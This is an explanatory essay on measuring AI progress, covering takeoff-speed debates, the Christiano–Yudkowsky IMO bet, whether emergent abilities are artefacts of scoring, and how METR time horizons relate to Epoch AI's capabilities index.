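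Gwern had said that GPT-3 mattered because it showed that the trends were continuing, which shocked people who had expected them to stop. That supports Christiano as much as Gwern, because the people who extrapolated were right. But when Gwern asked for anyone who had predicted in 2018 that a model of GPT-3's size would learn new tasks from a few examples, the other participant could not name one. GPT-3 was a small jump on the Penn Treebank, but its most striking abilities had no earlier trend to compare with, so no one could say how many years ahead of trend it was. GPT-3 also had roughly a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, so an ability that grows smoothly with size could have gone from almost nothing to respectable between the two models.

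### Output as a measure of AI

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people should not define takeoff in terms of economic growth. He cares most about the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to prevent an AI catastrophe. That point could come well before or well after growth accelerates, and he thinks it will probably come before. If it does, a four-year doubling would come too late to serve as a warning, or would never come.

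World output is also an odd scale for measuring technical progress. Suppose that people spend half their money on things AI can make cheaper and half on things it cannot, and that they keep buying the two in the same proportions. If AI cuts the cost of the first half tenfold, the economy can produce 1.8 times as much as before. A 10,000-fold cut raises that only to about twice as much. The further thousandfold improvement adds little because the half that AI cannot make cheaper limits total output.

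The opposite distortion is also possible. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest, and argues that AI could progress gradually yet hardly affect total output until it was about to transform the world. In an invented example, the AI part starts at a thousandth of the size of the rest, which grows by 3% a year. If the AI part triples every year, total output grows by 3% in the first year, 16% in the fifth and 78% in the seventh. The economy completes a four-year doubling about two months before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is slow. If the AI part quadruples every year, the one-year doubling begins about four months before the four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff is fast, although AI grows at a constant log-rate in both cases.

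Some forecasters measure takeoff speed by the share of work that AI could do instead of by economic output. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. Slow adoption does not affect this measure because it counts what AI could do. If AI that can do all of these tasks arrives by 2100, the report gives even odds that the transition will take less than three years and a 10% chance that it will take less than three months.

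The probability of a fast takeoff still depends on the starting point. The author gave a 25% chance to a takeoff of less than a year when counting from the date AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, but only 10% when counting from the date it can do 20% of AI research. Both estimates describe the same expected future, and they differ because he expected AI to automate AI research earlier than the rest of the economy.

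### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that could be settled soon and eventually found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which high-school students attempt six problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gives an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach the gold-medal standard in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had put the chance of gold-medal ability by the end of 2025 at 16% or more.

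Both men thus thought that gold was unlikely. Their estimates were only eight percentage points apart, but Yudkowsky's was twice Christiano's. The ratio determines how much the outcome should shift trust from one forecaster to the other. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, a gain that Christiano called one bit. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that result 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

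Christiano also wrote down in advance how losing the bet would change his estimates. His probability of a "hard" takeoff would rise from about 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. The first change implies that he considered an early gold medal 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming than if it was not. Yet he thought the bet would provide little evidence about extrapolating trends, since theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. He also thought it would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

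Yudkowsky gave his number mainly to express doubt about other people's confidence. He said the future is hard to predict and he would struggle to find anything to which he gave 75% and Christiano gave 25%. He also stressed that they had turned to the Olympiad only after he had named several events he thought more likely in Christiano's world than in his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy.

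In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six IMO problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold. The IMO's president confirmed Google's score, and three former medalists graded OpenAI's answers. Neither model solved problem 6, the hardest, so Christiano lost on the medal but not on the hardest problem. A reader's comment under Christiano's original post reports that he confirmed the result and that the prediction market on the question resolved to yes. By then, another reader had lost track of which views the bet was meant to test.

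Before the contest, Christiano wrote in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also thought he had overestimated the difficulty of a task in his own field. He had at first ruled out gold before 2026, but he raised his estimate the same week after looking at actual problems and medal cutoffs, without seeing any new AI result.

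### Why a medal cannot show a jump

A gold medal shows only that a score reached the cutoff. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The models solved the five problems rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, but not the sixth, rated 50. Suppose that an AI solves every problem up to some level of difficulty and none above it. Any level from 25 to just under 50 would then earn the same 35 points and gold medal. The result would therefore be the same for an AI that had improved from 24 to 25 as for one that had jumped from 10 to 45.

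Telling them apart requires results from before the contest, which suggest a modest advance. In May 2025, a Google model solved an American national olympiad problem rated 30. A year earlier, AlphaProof, a specialized Google system that writes formal proofs, had solved one rated 40. Epoch AI therefore sees the gold medal mainly as a gain in reliability, since the models wrote five proofs without a logical gap and had only one attempt at each.

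The comparison changes if it covers only general-purpose language models. Shortly before the contest, the best of these models could solve two of the six problems in the American olympiad, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025). Going from two problems to five in a few months looks much more abrupt than going from four, AlphaProof's score, to five in a year, though the problems were different.

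Several AI systems earned all 42 points in 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The best scores for 2024, 2025 and 2026 were therefore 28, 35 and 42, an increase of one problem a year. This pattern is not good evidence of steady progress, because the 2024 result took longer than the contest allows, the difficulty of the problems varies from year to year, and no score can exceed 42. Measured by the difficulty rating of the hardest problem solved, the best AI result fell from 40 in 2024 to 25 in 2025, because the 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50.

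The cutoff for gold also varies from year to year. Christiano estimated that a performance like the one in 2024 would be enough for gold in 10% to 20% of years. Luck with the problems could therefore have made the "breakthrough" come earlier without any change in the AI.

How early the medal came depends on which forecast it is compared with. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces a series of median predictions for the first AI gold medal. In July 2021 the median was 2043, a year later it was 2029, and by July 2024 it was 2026. The medal came in 2025, 18 years earlier than the first forecast and one year earlier than the last.

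*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, written after the result, argued that an existing trend had pointed to gold. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. OpenAI's o3 model had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 20 minutes. The post assumes nine more months of progress with a doubling every three months, which gives 160 minutes, more than the 90 minutes contestants have for each problem. A doubling every four months gives 95 minutes, and one every six months gives 57, which is too short. A critic objected to calling the result predictable when the prediction came afterwards. The objection has force because the extrapolation points to gold under only some of these doubling times.

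### Units, quantities and predictions

Some of the dispute would disappear if everyone used the same units. Whether a slow takeoff brings large effects sooner depends on the date one counts from. Hyperbolic growth contains a break if the expected trend is exponential, but not if it is hyperbolic. People could settle both points without changing their forecasts about AI.

Christiano and Yudkowsky really disagree about which quantity to measure, but partly because they have different purposes. Economic output is a reasonable measure for predicting when AI will make the world much richer. It is less useful to someone who fears losing control of AI, because Yudkowsky's scenario would not show up in output beforehand. Gwern was right that a smooth measure is of little use for predicting dangerous abilities until someone has shown how the two are related. Christiano was also right that "jumpy"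 events cannot count against his view if nobody will specify them in advance. The remedy is to measure the worrying abilities directly and often, before they reach the level that matters.

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on scales. In 2021 Christiano gave about a 70% chance to a gradual takeoff and Kokotajlo about 30%. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky would likely give far less than 30% to the economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. These estimates depend on whether an AI could be capable enough to double the economy without also being able to improve itself rapidly, and on whether governments and companies would adopt it in time. They also depend on whether some compact set of mental abilities, once assembled, suddenly works across almost every field, as Yudkowsky thinks happened in human evolution.

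Ordinary economic growth today does little to settle the dispute, since both men expect it to continue until fairly near the end. Christiano offered a bet on growth itself. Yudkowsky would win if, for example, the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that a bet that paid out only right before the end of the world would be unsatisfying.

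## Emergent abilities: sudden gains that depend on how answers are scored

GPT-3's most striking abilities had no earlier trend to compare with, and researchers soon called such abilities *emergent*. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. In the paper's charts, which put training compute on a logarithmic axis, performance stays near random guessing over a wide range and then climbs steeply.

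One example is simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training used about 2 × 10²² operations, and Google's LaMDA models until it used about 10²³. Another is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers thought its design or training method might be the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance without major changes to the design, using 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations. The claim drew attention from people concerned with safety because dangerous abilities could also appear without warning.

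### Ten tokens in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the scoring. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and an exact-match score gives credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets an answer of *L* tokens right with probability *p* to the power *L*. For ten tokens:

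| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

For a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 80% to 90% adds 24 points to the exact-match score, and raising it from 90% to 99% adds 56. At 50%, the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so a small test can make a weak ability look absent. On a hundred questions, the model will probably score zero.

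Schaeffer and colleagues also assumed that the model's loss per token (the logarithm of its perplexity) falls as a power of its number of parameters, *N*. The share of whole answers it gets right is then

accuracy = exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

where *c* is a constant and α is negative. In this formula, a longer answer does not make the curve any steeper on a logarithmic axis. It moves the same curve toward larger models. If the loss halves with each tenfold increase in parameters, a ten-token answer needs a model about 2,100 times as large as a one-token answer does to reach the same accuracy. So accuracy per token has a steep stretch too, but at much smaller sizes, and it looks gentle among models that are already past it.

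### Rescored answers and induced jumps

To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the correct answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped at the largest size. The researchers then rescored the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. On that measure, the models improved smoothly. Testing on more questions showed that even the smallest model was right more often than chance.

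They next surveyed published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. If the jumps came from the abilities themselves, they should have appeared under every reasonable metric, but at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases in Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities. One was exact match. The other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice questions disappeared under the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

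Finally, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. Networks that compress and rebuild pictures made steadily smaller errors as they grew, but the score jumped when the researchers counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff. Other networks improved smoothly at classifying handwritten characters, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they got credit only for classifying every character in a short sequence correctly.

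The image experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but they don't show that scoring rules created the jumps reported in language models. The 92% figure would be weaker evidence if BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics more than any others. The GPT-3 test is the most direct evidence, but it covers only four models. Schaeffer and colleagues stressed that they were questioning only the earlier reports, and that language models might still have emergent abilities.

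Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the correct sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, an answer of 2,724 has only one wrong digit but is 7,000 too low. They also consider the cutoff in the BIG-Bench survey too strict, because it required a model family's total gain to be more than 100 times its typical gain from one size to the next. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump.

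Edit distance can show early progress that exact-match scores don't record. Two models that both score zero on exact match stay tied however those scores are rescaled, but counting the wrong tokens in their answers can separate them.

### When only the whole answer counts

A smoother measure can be less useful when a single error ruins the whole answer. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number does not arrive, and a program with one wrong token may not run. At 80% accuracy per token, a user gets a correct ten-token answer about one time in nine, and at 99% about nine times in ten. For someone deciding whether to rely on the model, that change is as large as the exact-match score suggests. Accuracy per token is more useful for judging whether the change was predictable.

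Partial credit makes little sense for some tasks. Wei and colleagues give the example of unscrambling a word. The question already contains the letters, so a wrong answer can overlap heavily with the right one.

### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

Some sharp changes also remain when the metric changes. Wei and colleagues rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps were still there. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that one of those measures, ROUGE-L-Sum, is very sensitive to small changes in the error rate. Wei and colleagues also found that the loss on six tasks was already improving at model sizes where accuracy was still near chance, which supports the critics. But on three of those tasks, the loss curve also had a sharp bend at the size where accuracy jumped, and no smooth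 rescaling would remove that bend.

Berti and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Du and colleagues tracked models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters during training. Results on two large multiple-choice tests stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a certain value, then improved abruptly, even when the researchers scored answers with the Brier score or the probability of the correct option.

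Most charts of this kind show one training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values. At many sizes, the results formed a cluster of failures and a cluster of successes. As model size increased, the share of successes rose gradually, while the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer.

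Suppose the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average success rate over many runs rises in a straight line. But a developer who trains one model at each size will see each model either fail or succeed, and may reasonably report a jump. In the experiments, though, the cluster of successes did appear suddenly, once the models reached a minimum size.

Jumps can also occur within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the correct next token stayed very small, then rose sharply between two saved versions. Neither of the scoring effects that Schaeffer and colleagues described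 can explain this jump, because the measure involves only one token and no cutoff.

The timing of the jump varied across random seeds, though larger models usually made it earlier. The jump coincided with changes in the models' *attention patterns*, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns from 16 parts of the network into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. These models are tiny by current standards. The saved versions were also mostly 1,000 training steps apart, so the jump could be a very steep curve.

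Performance changes much more smoothly with size across large collections of models than in single training runs. Sun and Wang (2025), as summarized by Berti and colleagues, analyzed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. This is compatible with the jumps in single runs, because a curve fitted to thousands of models with different designs and training data averages over abrupt changes that happen at different sizes. Someone forecasting progress for the whole field can use the average, but a developer about to train one large model also needs to know how widely single runs vary.

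### Forecasting a jump in advance

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post replying to common objections, Wei argues that emergence is notable partly because it is hard to predict. A smooth curve found after the fact does not answer this point.

GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion, according to Berti and colleagues. Someone who had seen only the results for the two smaller models could have extended the trend in several ways, including on a scale of *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)). The table assumes that, on each scale, every tenfold increase in parameters brings the same gain.

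| Scale on which the trend is a straight line | Forecast for the largest model | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in points | 32% | 80% |
| Formula of Schaeffer and colleagues | 72% | 80% |
| Log-odds | 99% | 80% |

The largest model was far above the trend, slightly above it or well below it, depending on how the trend is measured. The gain per billion parameters fell from 1 point to 0.4. The formula comes closest to the actual result, whatever the number of tokens in the answer, but it appeared after the results. Its forecast is also sensitive to rounding, and could be anywhere from 63% to 81% if the 1% is a rounded figure.

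Developers have had some success forecasting task performance. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's results on a programming test, which extrapolated from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. The average result followed a smooth curve, although results on individual problems sometimes got worse as models grew. However, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

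A newer method makes the test easier instead of changing how the answers are scored. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained with the same recipe, using from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every model below 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2%, and the largest scored 25.9%. An ordinary forecast based on the models up to 10²² operations was 12 points too low.

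The researchers then gave the models varying amounts of help. In some experiments they showed the model part of a worked solution, and in others they let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence the choice of each token. With enough help even weak models scored above zero, and their scores rose smoothly with both compute and help. The researchers fitted one curve to all these results and used it to predict the score of a large model with no help. Using the second kind of help, and only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they came within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%. Across several model families and three benchmarks, adding results with help reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

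This jump was therefore predictable from models a thousand times smaller, on the same accuracy scale that made it look sudden. But the forecasts were for models that already existed, and they depended on averaging over several seeds. With one seed at each size, the mean error for this series of models rose from 3.3 points to 10.2, as expected from the random variation that Zhao and colleagues describe.

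### Points, errors and log-odds

Ordinary benchmark scores pose a similar problem even when nobody claims that an ability has emerged. In January 2017, Sarah Constantin wrote in *performance trends in ai* that progress in image recognition was slowing down, because accuracy in the ImageNet competition was leveling off. She later corrected the post. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so gains in points have to shrink near the top, however fast the error rate falls. When she plotted the negative logarithm of the error rate instead, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly linear, apart from a jump in 2012, when deep learning arrived.

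If the error rate halves every year, from 16% to 8%, 4% and 2%, accuracy rises by 8 percentage points, then 4, then 2, but every step is the same size on the logarithmic scale. In a follow-up post, Constantin called this scale more meaningful and compared it to Elo ratings.

One slowdown in her data also appears on a logarithmic scale. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the best error rate fell from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% within five years, but then took at least another decade to fall to about 0.2%. Halving the error rate took at least twice as long the second time.

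The next table compares several gains in different units, including the recent one on GSM8K, measured from the top of the smaller models' range. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives AlexNet's error rate in the 2012 ImageNet competition as 16.4%, when no earlier entry had gone below 25%.

| Gain in accuracy | Points | Correct answers multiplied by | Errors divided by | Log-odds |
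|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: 50% → 59% | 9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Invented: 90% → 99% | 9 | 1.1 | 10 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, 2012: 75% → 83.6% | 8.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3, three-digit addition: 8% → 80% | 72 | 10 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K, 2026: 2% → 25.9% | 23.9 | 13 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

The GSM8K gain is more than two and a half times as large as a rise from 90% to 99% in percentage points, but only slightly larger in log-odds. Measured by errors, the gain is minor because the model still gets three in four problems wrong, whereas a rise from 90% to 99% removes nine out of ten errors. Someone who pays people to find and fix mistakes will care most about the number of errors, while someone who can easily check answers and discard the bad ones may care more about the thirteenfold increase in correct answers.

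Log-odds are symmetric around 50%, depending mainly on the error rate near 100% and on the number of correct answers near zero. They are therefore less likely to show a false slowdown near 100%, but they also magnify small differences near zero. A rise from 0.5% to 2% is a gain of 1.4 in log-odds, half the size of the GSM8K jump, yet van Adrichem and colleagues treat scores in that range as a noise floor.

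Logarithmic scales also distort progress near perfect scores if the benchmark contains mistakes. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 1% of the questions, and a model's errors on the remaining questions fall from 4% of all questions to 2%, 1% and 0.5%. Its measured error rate falls from 5% to 3%, 2% and 1.5%. The true errors halve each time, but the measured ones shrink by a factor of 1.7, then 1.5, then 1.3, so steady progress looks like a slowdown on the logarithmic scale.

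### Many new answers from one new skill

All these units count questions, but learning one thing can let a model answer many new questions. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of a small language model to random values and retrained it with 80 different seeds on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored near 0%. At 10%, some still did, but others scored 25% or more.

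A model that guesses among four options scores 25%. Most of the difference therefore came from learning to reply in the required format, although the models above 25% had also recovered some knowledge. Someone who saw only the totals might have concluded that the model had made a breakthrough in 57 subjects at once. Measured in log-odds, a rise from exactly zero to 25% is infinite.

Shared skills also help explain how a cutoff on single questions can produce a jump in a whole benchmark. As models get larger, they may switch suddenly from the wrong option to the right one on each question, but if the questions differ in difficulty, the switches happen at different model sizes and the average score rises gradually. The average jumps only if many questions switch at about the same model size, for example because they all require reading the same kind of chart. *From Approximation to Emergence*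 (2026) recommends checking whether an apparent jump remains with other metrics, other prompts and separate scores for different groups of questions, and whether researchers can find a mechanism behind it.

Two models with the same score can also have very different abilities. Suppose that one always solves the same 2 problems out of 100, while another has a 10% chance of solving each of 20 problems. Both average 2%. With ten attempts at each problem, the first still solves 2, but the second solves about 13 at least once. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. The ranking by average score had almost nothing in common with the ranking by problems solved at least once in 50 attempts.

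On GSM8K, the evidence is mixed on whether models gain a single new skill. When the researchers showed the models worked solutions with half the words hidden, accuracy rose gradually with size, and all but the smallest models scored above 7%. This suggests that several abilities improve together. But when the researchers revealed the solution in order from the beginning, models below 10²² operations scored at most 12% even after seeing all of it. Part of those models' difficulty was probably in following a worked solution through to a final answer, rather than in the mathematics.

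## One set of models, two curves: METR's time horizons and Epoch's capabilities index

Models from three years ago would have scored near zero on a test hard enough to separate this year's models, so tracking AI over several years requires a measure that covers a wider range of ability. Two such measures are widely used. METR reports the length of task that an AI can complete, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR's numbers rise ever more steeply, from a few minutes in 2023 to about a working week in late 2026, while Epoch AI's rise in a nearly straight line. The two groups rate many of the same models, and most of the difference between the curves comes from the units on the vertical axis. People nonetheless cite METR's curve as evidence that AI progress is exploding and Epoch AI's as evidence that it is steady.

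### From task length to time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that an AI completes half the time. METR collected tasks, mostly in software engineering, and timed skilled people on them. The version in use in early 2026 had 228 tasks. Typically about four people attempted each one, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI then attempted the tasks on its own, usually several times. The AI's working time doesn't affect its horizon, so a twelve-hour horizon does not mean that the AI worked for twelve hours.

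METR fits a logistic curve to each AI's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and α and β are constants fitted to that AI. The left side is the log-odds of success. It is zero when *p* is 50%, so the 50% horizon is the time at which log₂ *t* equals α/β.

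OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR results posted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The odds of success therefore fall from 4:1 to 1:1 over 2.45 doublings of task length, or by about 43% per doubling. At that rate, GPT-5 would complete 36% of tasks that take a person four and a half hours and 24% of those that take nine.

Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI at its 50% horizon is closer to reliably solving half of the tasks of that length and reliably failing the other half than to having an even chance on each one. Of the sets of attempts by one AI at one task, 83% were all successes or all failures. The figure would be about 60% if each attempt were independent and succeeded with the fitted probability.

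### One score from many benchmarks

Most benchmarks come without human task times, so Epoch AI infers difficulty from the AI scores themselves. Its index uses an item response model:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is the *link function*, the assumed curve that converts a gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score.

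Suppose a benchmark's discrimination, α, is 1. A model whose capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty should score 27%, a model level with it 50%, and a model two units above it 88%. Epoch AI runs this calculation in reverse, searching for the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit all the published scores at once. A model that was never run on a benchmark can still be compared with one that was, as long as other benchmarks connect them, just as Elo ratings can compare players who have never met.

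The index's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI currently fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. An earlier version gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7. The ECI is therefore at best an interval scale.

### Why only one of the curves bends upward

METR's equation can be rearranged to put the horizon, *h*, on the right:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

This has the same form as Epoch AI's equation, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The ECI's natural counterpart is therefore the logarithm of the time horizon, not the horizon itself. If both groups measured the same underlying ability and that ability rose by an equal amount each year, the ECI would rise in a straight line and the time horizon would grow exponentially.

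The same thing happens if one counts solved tasks. Suppose a suite has ten tasks that take a person one minute, ten that take two minutes, ten that take four, and so on. If an AI masters one more group each year, it solves ten more tasks a year, while the length of the longest task it can do doubles. METR's suite behaves much like this. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, found that solving another 6% of its tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

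The exponential growth is still a finding, not just a consequence of the formula. METR timed people separately from testing AIs, and the fit doesn't use the AIs' release dates. AI success could also have turned out to have little to do with how long tasks take people. On questions about videos, the relation was weak, and METR's researchers doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure there.

### GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5

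The choice of axis matters most when people compare one generation of models with the next. METR's original estimates were 9 seconds for GPT-3, about 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 137 minutes for GPT-5.

| Unit | GPT-3 → GPT-4 | GPT-4 → GPT-5 | Second step relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human working time | 4.9 minutes | 132 minutes | 27 times |
| Doublings of the horizon | 5.1 | 4.8 | 0.9 times |
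| Early version of Epoch AI's index | – | – | about 2 times |

With METR's later estimate of 4 minutes for GPT-4, the first ratio becomes 35, so "about 30 times" is as precise as the data allow. The ratio in doublings stays close to one. The second step took 29 months, compared with 34 for the first, so the average doubling time fell slightly, from 6.7 months to 6.1.

As Lewis recounts, the factor of two comes from the paper that introduced Epoch AI's index. The paper treats the result as puzzling, because many people had found GPT-5 less impressive than GPT-4. It suggests that GPT-3's score may be unreliable, since few of the benchmarks had results for models that old. The current index gives some support to this explanation. GPT-4 scores 126.2 on it and GPT-5 scores 150, a gap of 23.8 points. If the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was half as large, GPT-3 would score about 114, which is higher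 than the 113 scored by the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later and better model.

Their other suggestion was that people had already seen most of the second step by the time GPT-5 came out. OpenAI had released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including o3 in April 2025. GPT-5 scored only 2.9 points higher than o3 on the ECI, and its time horizon was 137 minutes compared with o3's 92, a gain of 0.6 doublings. Soon after GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps. A user who moved from o3 to GPT-5 and one who moved straight from GPT-4 could therefore disagree about whether GPT-5 was a big improvement, even if each described their experience accurately.

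The users' impression could still be right. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and letters may have gained more from GPT-4 than from GPT-5, however much each model improved on software tasks. A better scale cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about which ability to measure.

### More than everything that came before

Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of 719 minutes. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. Lewis points out that if capability is proportional to the time horizon, ten weeks of work at one company advanced AI more than all the previous work in the field.

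The same is true of any quantity that doubles regularly. If the doubling time is six months, the latest seven months always add more than all the earlier months combined. The next table compares the step with the progress since GPT-4, using METR's later estimate of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and Epoch AI's scores for all three models.

| Unit | GPT-4 → Opus 4.5 (32 months) | Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 (2.4 months) | Second step relative to first |
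|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 289 | 426 | 1.5 times |
| Doublings | 6.2 | 1.3 | 0.21 times |
| ECI points | 23.8 | 5.0 | 0.21 times |

The last step is larger than all the earlier gains since GPT-4 combined when measured in minutes, but about a fifth as large as those gains when measured in doublings or ECI points. The close agreement between doublings and ECI points is partly luck, since GPT-4's horizon is rounded and its ECI score has a 90% interval from 121 to 130. But the logarithm of the horizon clearly resembles the ECI far more than the horizon itself does.

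Opus 4.6 arrived somewhat ahead of trend on both measures. Its gain of 1.3 doublings would take about five months at the four-month doubling time in METR's chart at that point. Its gain of 5 points on the ECI would take a little over four months at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year. Both gains came in 2.4 months. But this compares two models from one company, and Opus 4.6 did not set a record on the ECI, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached the same level two months earlier.

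The size of the step also depends on the success rate. Lewis reports that the 80% horizon grew 1.4-fold, which is half a doubling, compared with 1.3 doublings for the 50% horizon. The 50% figure is also very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. If Opus 4.5's horizon is treated as exact, the gain could have been anything from a tenth of a doubling to almost four doublings.

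A model's estimated time horizon can fall when the model succeeds at more tasks. Opus 4.6 failed some short tasks, and according to Lewis, editing the data so that it succeeds at all of them lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length. With the edited data, the gain over Opus 4.5 would be 0.9 doublings. Giving every AI the same slope largely avoids the problem, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it also predicts held-out results better on 11 of their 12 measures.

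### The argument that capability has "no good y-axis"

Lewis argues from such cases that AI capability has no interval scale, which is the minimum needed to say how fast AI is improving. He sees the ECI and the time horizon as essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and thinks neither measures capability itself.

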